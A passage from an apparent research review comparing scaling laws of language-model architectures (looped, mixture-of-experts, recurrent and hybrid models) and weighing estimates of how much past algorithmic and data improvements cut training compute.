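Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately. On a small model, they swept the learning rates, weight decay, initialization and other settings in two rounds. They then found the best number of training tokens per stored parameter, which was 5 for the ordinary transformer, 6 with the boundary operator and 7 or 8 with growth. For the growing models, they also searched for the best moment to add passes. Finally, they set a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger. Without that rule, the ordinary transformer suffers most at scale, which makes the new designs look better than they are.

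With these settings, they trained a series of models for each design at increasing compute, up to about 10^20 FLOPs. The table gives each design's compute multiplier over the ordinary transformer. Three of the figures for tied models are calculated from published ratios between designs.

| Design | At 10^18 FLOPs | At 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra layers, no boundary operator | 1.08 | 1.08 |
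| Boundary operator, one pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, two tied passes | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Boundary operator, two untied passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Tied growth from two to four passes | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Untied growth from two to four passes | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Several pairs of rows differ in only one respect, so the effects can be separated. Extra layers alone give a flat gain of 8 percent, which is an improvement in the constant. The operator adds almost nothing to the running time, and its advantage grows with the budget. With two passes, separate weights beat shared ones by 6 to 8 percent, and the gap shows no sign of widening. Looping alone doesn't help, since the tied model with two passes does no better than the model that has the operator and runs its core once. Growth does help, and its multiplier over the untied model with a fixed two passes rises from 1.09 to 1.16.

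The fitted exponents agree with this. On FineWeb, a large collection of web text, untied growth has a compute exponent of 0.1168, compared with 0.1113 for the ordinary transformer. On FineWeb-Edu, a more selective collection, the exponents are 0.1146 and 0.1095. The exponent for untied growth is about 5 percent higher on both datasets. The standard errors are below 0.001, but this assumes that both designs share the loss floor fitted to the ordinary transformer. A real difference of 5 percent would contradict the universality hypothesis, although exponents fitted to ordinary transformers differ from one another by twice as much.

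Two further results support the depth explanation. Chen and colleagues converted the state after each block into a prediction and recorded the block from which the prediction stayed close to the model's final prediction. At 10^20 FLOPs, this was block 20 in the deep model without the operator, block 24 in the equally deep model with it, and block 36 in the growing model. They also trained ladders in which models became wider but not deeper, and there the operator still helped, but by a constant factor.

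The better exponent therefore depends on models getting deeper as they grow. The recipe fixes the ratio of width to depth, so depth increases as roughly the sixth root of compute. The largest of the growing models in the experiment ends training with 53 blocks. At 10^25 FLOPs, the same recipe would give a model about 240 blocks, and nobody has tested whether the operator and the copied cores still work at that depth.

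### When growth would reach a tenfold saving

To test the extrapolation, Chen and colleagues trained one larger model with untied growth on FineWeb-Edu. It grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters and used 1.23 × 10^21 FLOPs, eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the predicted curve. Their fitted laws give a multiplier of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs, 1.8 at the budget of this run and 2.7 at 10^25.

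The run confirms only one of the two curves used to calculate the multiplier. No ordinary transformer was trained with the same budget, so the figure of 1.8 compares the growing model with an extrapolated baseline. If an ordinary transformer would also have beaten its forecast by 0.03, the run provides little evidence about the gap between the two.

The projection gives the rate at which the advantage grows:

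log10(2.7/1.6) / 5 ≈ 0.045.

Each tenfold increase in compute thus raises the multiplier by 0.045 orders of magnitude, or about 11 percent. Going from 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs to 10 takes another 0.57 orders of magnitude, which at this rate would require 12 to 13 more orders of magnitude of compute, or between 10^37 and 10^38 FLOPs. The multipliers measured on FineWeb rise more slowly, by 0.038 orders of magnitude per tenfold increase in compute, and would not reach 10 until about 10^41 FLOPs. For the multiplier to rise from 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs to 10 at 10^25, the exponent would have to be about 19 percent higher than the ordinary transformer's, rather than 5 percent.

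Chen and colleagues also report a much larger figure. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model matches GPT-3 13B, which OpenAI described in 2020, with about 20 times less compute. The two models score 0.3865 and 0.3852 on CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which guessing scores zero, and their training budgets differ by a factor of 19. But the models also differ in training data, optimizer and much of the recipe, and the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. Chen and colleagues call the figure indicative, not a controlled comparison.

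According to their own curves, an ordinary transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing model to match the CORE scores of the GPT-3 models. That much of the gain could come from the architecture. The remaining factor of five to eight comes from everything else, including a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 from using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb.

All these multipliers are relative to a dense transformer trained on fresh text. Looping becomes more useful when text is scarce. With 100 million tokens repeated ten times, the best number of passes rose from about one to about seven as the compute budget grew, and adding passes matched the best loss of a well-tuned ordinary model using 2.2 times less compute. With only four repetitions, the best number of passes stayed between one and two. Looping probably helps because overfitting depends on how many parameters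 a model stores, not how many blocks it runs, so a loop adds depth without adding to the overfitting. These runs were very small, at up to about 10^19 FLOPs.

### Looping at equal compute

Looped language models became popular because they can match ordinary models several times their size on some reasoning tasks. But each extra pass through the looped layers takes as much compute as adding the same number of new layers, so comparisons at equal size give the looped model more compute. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) compared the two kinds of model at equal compute. They trained 116 dense models at six compute budgets from 4.6 × 10^17 to 2.2 × 10^19 FLOPs. Every model ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary models had 20 different layers, while the looped models had four layers that ran once and a shared block that ran two, four or eight times to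 make up the other 16.

To put a value on repetition, they replaced the parameter count in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with an effective count:

N_eff = N_once + r^φ · N_rec.

N_once is the number of parameters used once, N_rec the number in the shared block and r the number of passes. The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps, where 0 means no benefit and 1 means as much benefit as adding new blocks. The fit gave 0.46, with a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, four passes through a block help as much as 1.9 different blocks but take as much compute as four. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary one with a billion.

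The looped models had a higher loss than ordinary ones at every budget, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. To see whether scale would close the gap, Schwethelm and colleagues trained a four-pass model and an ordinary one at about 4 × 10^20 FLOPs, 20 times the largest budget in the grid. The looped model's loss was still 0.061 nats higher, in the middle of the range of gaps for smaller four-pass models. By their fit for ordinary transformers, reducing loss by that much takes more than twice the compute.

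Chen and colleagues' table is mostly consistent with this. Its looped model beats the ordinary transformer by a quarter, but the boundary operator does equally well without any loop. Both studies therefore found no saving from repetition alone on fresh text, though they disagree about how much it worsens results. Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models lose more parameters to sharing. With two passes, the shared block accounts for 16 of the 20 layers they run, compared with 6 of 11 in one of Chen and colleagues' smaller models.

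The connection between passes also matters a great deal. Schwethelm and colleagues replaced the simple link with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the state and mix them. This raised φ to 0.65, and the two-pass model matched or beat the ordinary transformer at some budgets. That comparison favours looping, because better connections can also help models without loops and the ordinary transformer wasn't given hyperconnections. In one of Chen and colleagues' small tied models, leaving the input e out of the step before the coda, as earlier looped designs had done, raised the loss by 0.02 nats.

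### Looped experts

A looped model reuses its layers and so has fewer parameters, which adding experts can make up for. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (Lee, Biloki and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models, each with and without a loop, at four budgets from 5 × 10^16 to 10^18 FLOPs. The looped models ran eight layers twice, and the others ran 16 layers once. Looping made dense models worse. The looped expert model beat the ordinary dense model but lost to the expert model without a loop. The looped expert model's exponent in model size was 0.077, against 0.076 for the dense model, so at this tiny scale experts improved the constant and looping reduced the gain.

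Lee and colleagues attribute the better result with experts to the router, which can send a token to different experts on each pass. In seven of the eight layers, 25 to 53 percent of tokens went to two new experts on the second pass, and 4 to 14 percent went to the same pair. If the second pair were chosen at random from the eight experts, those shares would be 54 and 4 percent, so in some layers the second choice was nearly independent of the first.

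*SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ByteDance, is the most favourable to looping. It compares looped and ordinary expert models with nearly the same FLOPs per token, total parameters and memory for earlier tokens. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. They are narrower to offset the extra computation, and have more experts to restore the total parameter count. In one pair, the width falls from 1,280 to 1,056 and the number of experts per layer rises from 192 to 288. Three or four passes did worse than two, because the model had to be even narrower.

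The largest models had 54 billion non-embedding parameters, and the compute budgets ranged from 1.3 × 10^19 to 2.2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The looped model had the lower loss at every size and sparsity. Sparsity here is the share of parameters that a token does not use, estimated from FLOPs. *SMELT* reports the saving as a percentage of FLOPs, which the table converts to multipliers.

| Sparsity | At 10^20 FLOPs | At 10^21 | At 10^22 (extrapolated) |
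|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| 95% | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| 97% | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.24 |

The fitted compute exponent is 0.250 with the loop and 0.237 without. This 5.5 percent difference is close to what Chen and colleagues found for growth. The baseline is already a sparse expert model, so the gain would come on top of the saving from experts. But the uncertainty is large, with 95 percent intervals at 10^22 FLOPs for the two sparser groups ranging from no saving to about a twofold saving.

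The forecast also depends heavily on a small difference between the loss floors. *SMELT* fits a separate floor for each architecture, and the looped model's is 0.005 nats higher, which the paper attributes to noise. For the sparsest models, the published coefficients, taken literally, give a multiplier that peaks at about 1.3 near 10^23 FLOPs and falls back to about 1 by 10^25. If the floors are equal and the multiplier grows from its value at 10^21 as the exponents imply, it reaches about 1.9 instead.

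Some evidence suggests that loss understates the benefit of looping. On MMLU, the looped model scored higher than the ordinary one in 29 of the 30 comparisons where the ordinary one was clearly above chance, and its benchmark scores were generally better than expected from its loss. Of the kinds of text in the training data, code benefited most. The mechanism probably differs from the one Lee and colleagues propose. In *SMELT*'s models, the two passes mostly used the same experts, and the second pass strengthened the changes made by the first.

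Researchers at Meta looked at what happens with more passes. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, trained models with 0.3 to 1 billion active parameters, 1 to 16 experts and up to eight passes. Their law also uses an effective parameter count, but one that levels off:

N_eff = N_act + κ1 · N_loop · (1 - e^(-(R-1)/κ2)).

N_act is the number of active parameters, N_loop is the number in the loop and R is the number of passes. Looping adds at most κ1 times the parameters in the loop, however large R becomes. In tests on dense models with 16 passes, twice the number used for fitting, this law had a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the power law of Schwethelm and colleagues. Sparser models have higher κ1 and κ2, so they gain more from looping and their gains level off later.

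Under this law, looping is mainly a way to save memory. For a budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOPs and 3 gigabytes of memory for the weights, the predicted best model has 1 billion active parameters and makes two passes. With 10 gigabytes, it has more experts and no loop. A large test is consistent with these predictions. It compared a looped model with 1.3 billion total parameters to an ordinary expert model with 2.9 billion, at equal training compute (about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs). With five passes, the looped model scored higher on the BBH reasoning tasks (31.8 against 29.8) but lower on school mathematics (41.2 against 42.9). Its average over 14 benchmarks was also lower (46.9 against 50.2), with the widest gaps in factual knowledge, and it needed 1.8 times as much compute per token when in use. Unlike *SMELT*, this test did not match total parameters, which probably explains much of the difference between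 their results.

### Recurrent layers in place of attention

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text, and the model must keep a record of all the earlier tokens in memory. A recurrent layer compresses the earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, which it updates with each new token. Recurrent layers include linear attention, state-space models such as Mamba, and xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that can train in parallel.

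*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published scaling comparison. They trained 292 dense transformers and 380 xLSTM models, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. Most texts were 8,192 tokens long. They counted the FLOPs of attention exactly because 6ND omits them, and the two architectures differ in this part of the computation. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformers at every budget.

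The best xLSTM model for a given compute budget was also larger than the best transformer. When Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of the best models against their size, both architectures fell close to a single line. They attribute the difference in size to recurrence, which takes fewer FLOPs than attention and so leaves more compute for a bigger model. If so, parameters are about equally useful in both architectures, and xLSTM performs better because it needs less compute to process text. In tests with texts of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget shrank as texts got longer, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

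If that explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as models grow, unless texts get longer too. In a standard transformer block of width d, the matrix multiplications take about 24d² FLOPs per token, and attention over a text of T tokens adds about 2Td on average. At 8,192 tokens, attention adds 67 percent in a block of width 1,024, 17 percent at width 4,096 and 4 percent at 16,384. Replacing attention can save at most this added compute. In a ladder with a fixed text length, recurrence therefore has its largest advantage in the smallest models, and extrapolating that advantage to very large models would overstate it.

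Text length can affect the scaling exponent if it grows with the compute budget. Suppose loss falls with text length T as T^(-p), and most of the compute C goes into processing longer texts. With attention, total compute for a text rises as T², so loss falls as C^(-p/2). With a recurrent layer, compute rises as T and loss falls as C^(-p), which doubles the exponent. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that replacing full attention with a mostly local form raised the training exponent by a factor of 1.39. This may be a similar effect, since such systems predict what a user will choose from a long history of past actions. Over three orders of magnitude of compute, an exponent that much higher would be worth a factor of about seven in compute. Language models are a less promising case because most of their compute goes into parameters rather than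 text length.

*On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), a smaller test with images, compares linear and standard attention in vision transformers of three sizes. The loss followed a similar power law with both, so the only benefit of linear attention was that it processes long sequences with less computation. Three sizes are too few to detect a difference of a few percent in the exponent.

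### Mixing recurrence with attention

A fixed-size state cannot hold everything, so recurrent models have trouble copying text and recalling details from far back. Hybrid models keep some attention layers for copying and recall, and use recurrent layers for the rest. At the Allen Institute for AI, Merrill, Li and colleagues (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026) tested this idea on a much larger scale than the other experiments here. They took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that can erase old information from its state. Both models trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOPs per model.

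The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU with 49 percent fewer. Since the two models use about the same compute per token, these savings correspond to compute multipliers of 1.5 and 2.0. They came from learning more from each token rather than from reducing the compute used for attention. The layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced had a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the 4,096 before it, so they already used limited compute.

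The gain looks like an improvement in the scaling law's constant. In Merrill and colleagues' fits, which hold the exponents fixed, the data coefficient is 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With a data exponent of about one third, the hybrid needs 31 percent fewer tokens at any budget, close to the 35 percent saved by the 7-billion-parameter model. These fits can't show whether the exponent changed, but if it had improved much, the 7-billion-parameter model should have saved far more than the 31 percent estimated from small models.

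Merrill and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the gain. They prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running code that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone, and they argue that a more expressive architecture should need less data even on unrelated tasks. The benchmark results are less clear-cut. After the main phase of training, the hybrid was better at mathematics but worse at code, where it scored 17.1 against 19.6. After further training on selected data, it led in every main category.

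The hybrid's advantage on long texts is larger. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long input, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both used the same method of extending the context. A different method, which Merrill and colleagues did not try on Olmo 3, raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. Each recurrent layer needs about 1 megabyte of memory to store information from earlier tokens, compared with 16 for a sliding-window layer and 128 for a common form of full attention over 32,000 tokens.

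Several developers have released hybrids, including Moonshot AI with Kimi Linear and Alibaba with Qwen3-Next. Merrill and colleagues note that such models had shown encouraging results, but that large controlled comparisons with transformers were lacking. *Olmo Hybrid* provides such a comparison for a dense model. The multiplier of 1.5 may be smaller for a model that also uses experts, because experts and recurrent layers could save some of the same compute.

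## What past architectural changes contributed

The history of language models gives a rough idea of how often a new design brings a tenfold gain. The best-known estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is more than four factors of ten. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain came from a single change, the move from LSTMs to transformers, and that the value of this change grew because developers kept using more compute. If a steady stream of inventions had produced the gain instead, another factor of ten would be nothing unusual.

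### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered published results on two standard sources of test text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They had enough information on 231 models, with training budgets up to eight orders of magnitude apart. To these they fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with efficiency factors that grow with the publication date:

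L = a/(N·e^(nt))^α + b/(D·e^(mt))^β.

Here t is time in years, and n and m are the growth rates of parameter and data efficiency. The compute needed for a given loss falls at the combined rate n + m. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula. In their preferred one, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The 22,000 figure comes from extending this trend from 2014 to 2023, although later papers usually give the period as 2012 to 2023. The same calculation gives a few hundred at the slow end of the interval and tens of millions at the fast end. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000.

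Their data also can't settle whether the scaling exponents changed over time, because variants in which they did fitted almost as well as the preferred one, in which only the efficiency factors changed. The formula can't separate better algorithms from better training data either. The term they added for the transformer lowers the reducible loss by 4.6 percent, which they convert to a compute multiplier of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That term cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it can't show whether the transformer changed the slope.

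Whitfill (2025) points out a more basic problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, but methods vary, and developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good theirs are. If developers with better methods use less data, the fit underestimates the value of data and attributes the difference to the passage of time. If they use more, the error goes the other way.

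Ho and colleagues estimate a data exponent of about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments gave about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the rate may be nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, dividing the whole rate by nine would reduce the factor of 22,000 to 3. Whitfill stresses that the exponents may differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and as 93 percent when it was -0.5. The objection therefore makes the factor of 22,000 very doubtful but doesn't provide a better estimate. Ho, writing later for Epoch AI, concedes that it is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

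### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They published their results in November 2025 and revised them in 2026; the figures below are from the revision unless stated otherwise. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

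| Improvement | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling each token's vector before attention and feed-forward layers instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method that adapts the size of each parameter's updates, instead of simpler gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the nonlinear function in feed-forward layers | 1.17 |
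| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Each of these changes gives less than a twofold gain, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. The separate estimates for normalization, position encoding, nonlinear function and learning-rate schedule multiply to 3.55, but a model with all four reverted needed only 1.33 times the compute. With the move from an LSTM to a transformer included, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9, so multiplying published improvements together will overestimate progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern design depend on one another, so an old part does more harm in a new model than it did in the model it came from.

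The combined figures depend somewhat on the method. Fitted scaling laws give 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9. Either way, the total at this scale is below ten. Multiplying 7.9 by estimates from the literature of 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers gives about 76, which is still a factor of 290 below 22,000.

### The slope of the LSTM

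To see whether scale explains the shortfall, Gundlach and colleagues trained three scaling ladders on the same web text. One consisted of LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters. The other two, one of modern transformers and one of older-style transformers, ranged from 1.6 to 29 million. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats for all three ladders and fitted the loss above it.

The compute exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers' exponents differ by about 4.5 percent. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible, although it would give a 1.7-fold gain over five orders of magnitude of compute. The modern transformer's exponent is 39 percent higher than the LSTM's, about twice the advantage needed for a tenfold gain over the same range.

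The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. This growing gap is strong evidence that architecture can change the exponent. It shows that a model outside the class of today's language models can have a very different slope, but it doesn't refute Liu and Gore's universality hypothesis, which concerns models within that class.

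Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The table shows the resulting gains. The last column gives each change's share of the total logarithmic gain, since the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan and colleagues' split of size and data | 352 | 72% |
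| Rebalancing to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The architecture and the rebalancing together account for 88 percent. The total is a factor of 6.5 below 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap. This rough agreement only weakly supports either figure, because the 22,000 is very uncertain and the first version of the accounting reached 6,930, about twice the revised total.

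### The gain from Chinchilla rebalancing

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 from a formula. They assumed that developers had followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice exactly, and used Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to work out how much compute that wasted. The multiplier is about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOPs and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. It passes ten at about 2 × 10^23, so in theory rebalancing was another tenfold gain for the largest models.

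The gain from rebalancing model size and training data was probably smaller in practice than the formula implies. The formula gives a multiplier of 14 at Gopher's budget, but it assumes the developer followed advice that would have produced a model of about 800 billion parameters. Gopher had 280 billion, and its actual split wasted only about half its compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected coefficients, the multiplier at Gopher's budget is about 6, even for a developer who followed the old advice exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many developers used. Rebalancing is in any case a change to the training recipe that any architecture could adopt.

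### Progress relative to what

If architectures differ in slope, the measured rate of progress depends on which one serves as the reference. According to the fitted exponents, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute budget. Suppose a developer trains a transformer with 10^18 FLOPs and, some years later, uses the same recipe to train another with 10^20. Algorithms would appear to have become about six times more efficient if the LSTM is the reference, but not to have improved at all if the first transformer is.

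Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a similar example to argue that the trend found by Ho and colleagues is largely an artefact. A one-time change keeps producing gains as budgets grow, and a statistical model based only on dates counts those gains as new inventions.

Holding compute fixed shows how large this effect could be. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports, from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 if compute budgets grow as they actually did. With the budget held at 10^18 FLOPs, the gain is 155-fold, and most of that comes from replacing the LSTM. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large budgets and describes an extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, T) · T for algorithm quality A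 and training compute T. Under this formula, raising A above T adds nothing unless T also increases.

Observational data are unlikely to show how strong the effect is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, had too few starting models at widely different budgets to test for it.

### How reliable the LSTM comparison is

The accounting's weakest point is how far it extrapolates. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOPs and the largest transformer run about twice that, so the accounting extends the transformer's curve by roughly five orders of magnitude. Ho, in the Epoch AI article, calls this heroic and adds that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The LSTM's curve has to be extended even further, by some eight orders of magnitude, because an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOPs to match a transformer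 trained with 1.3 × 10^22.

Small errors in the scaling exponents can greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent in each direction, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The statistical errors of the fits are much smaller than that, but they don't cover mistakes in tuning or design.

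The LSTM ladder may be steeper or shallower than it should be for several reasons:

- Every LSTM had one layer, while the transformers became deeper as they became wider. Chen and colleagues found that their better exponent disappeared when models stopped getting deeper, so some of the gap may come from depth. Gundlach and colleagues did test LSTMs with two layers, which were worse at every size and had a lower exponent, but nobody tried adding layers as the models grew.
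- The models read only 128 tokens at a time, and the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs predict as well as transformers near the start of a text and fall behind later on. Short texts therefore hide part of the transformer's advantage, while the 32-token limit may handicap the LSTM.
- Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Simply removing dropout, a standard safeguard against overfitting, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. There may be other settings of that kind that nobody has found.

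The LSTM also predates 2012, and its descendant xLSTM outperformed transformers in Beck and colleagues' tests. The large multiplier is therefore a gain over one old recurrent network, and recurrent networks in general may not scale as poorly.

The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts is an assumption, and it is probably too low. Forethought points out that most measured savings are larger and seem to grow with scale. A larger factor would raise the total gain and reduce the share that came from replacing the LSTM.

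Independent estimates of the transformer's value are lower than 352, but most of them apply to smaller budgets. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used the training compute reported in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs and did as well at translation as a rival that took 7.7 × 10^19, a multiplier of 23. The larger one used about 50 times less compute than another rival, but that rival was an ensemble of several models, which inflates the figure. Extrapolated to 2017 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues' curves give 77. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a factor of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but it comes from an older study of translation that Ho and colleagues cite. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is the 7.2 from the statistical fit. It applies to the largest models, at 10^25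 FLOPs, where Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain in the thousands.

### Better data or better algorithms

Some gains credited to better algorithms may come from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) compares two open models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures are nearly identical, yet Qwen3 is far more capable, which Millidge attributes mainly to a larger dataset that covers the tasks people test. Millidge offers this as an impression from working in the field and proposes testing it by training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data.

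Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of that experiment. They chose one open training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which consists of pages selected as useful by a trained classifier. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

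At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the newest recipe and newest data gained only about 15-fold over the oldest pair, based on the joint rate of 1.57-fold a year. That is about a third of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two separate gains, similar to the result in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

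The result supports Millidge for small transformers, but it doesn't show that data mattered more than architecture over the whole period. The series starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the move from LSTMs, and its newest recipe is a dense transformer. Patel and Han also expect careful data selection to help small models most, because large ones can learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites a study that found that filtering helped less as compute grew, until no filtering was best. Patel and Han also argue that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger runs possible, which a compute multiplier doesn't measure.

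The two accounts also use different measures, since Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed and compared losses, while Patel and Han compared benchmark scores. In the comments on *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, a forum post about Millidge's essay, one reader points out that the 22,000 figure is based on loss, so better data may explain little of it. A coauthor of the Gundlach paper replies that the paper doesn't claim data fills the remaining gap, and that its measure leaves out much of what makes models more useful. Still, training text that resembles Wikipedia more closely would lower the loss on WikiText, so data could account for some of the missing factor of 6.5.

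Ho's own view in the Epoch AI article is that data and scale both matter, but neither clearly accounts for the measured total. One reason to give data more weight is that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains can't easily explain. Another is distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities using 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

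Byrnes divides progress into five categories, which keeps these effects apart:

| Category | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| The learning algorithm itself | The transformer, then probably less than 10 times since 2018 |
| Methods that make long texts practical | Important, but not quantified |
| Faster code for particular hardware | Perhaps 3 to 20 times for a given setup, with a ceiling |
| Better data, including distillation | Large, but hard to quantify |
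| New kinds of training and use, such as reasoning and tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's score on the CORE benchmark. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold drop could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster code and 8 from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, and Byrnes claims no expertise in training language models. But the 5 for algorithms is close to Patel and Han's measured 3.7 for recipes, and the 8 for data is not far from their 12.

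### How often a tenfold gain has appeared

The transformer is the only architectural change since 2012 with good evidence of a tenfold gain at the frontier. The exact size of that gain is very uncertain, but nearly all the estimates for 2017 budgets and above exceed ten. The exception is Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2, whose interval reaches 45.7. Mixture-of-experts may be a second case, if the growth that Tian and colleagues' law predicts continues up to the largest budgets. Chinchilla rebalancing gives a tenfold gain only when compared with a recipe that the largest models didn't follow, and the gain from data combines several years of work on many datasets.

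One event in about fourteen years is weak evidence about the underlying rate. If such changes arrive at random, a 95 percent interval for the rate runs from one every two and a half years to one every five centuries. The published record may also be incomplete. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that companies regularly find small compute multipliers and "every once in a while very large ones (~10x)", but gave no examples. Byrnes suspects that some of these gains restore efficiency lost when a company buys more chips, in which case they would already appear in its compute budget.

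The transformer's advantage was visible early. By Gundlach and colleagues' fits, its multiplier over the LSTM passed ten at about 2 × 10^15 FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the smaller of the original transformers. The 2017 translation results also showed a roughly tenfold gain. They didn't show that the gain would keep growing, because that takes a ladder of training runs at increasing compute for each architecture. Such ladders would have been feasible at the time, since Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip that went on sale in 2017. The penalty for splitting compute poorly between model size and data was harder to see, because it was close to zero at 10^20 FLOPs.

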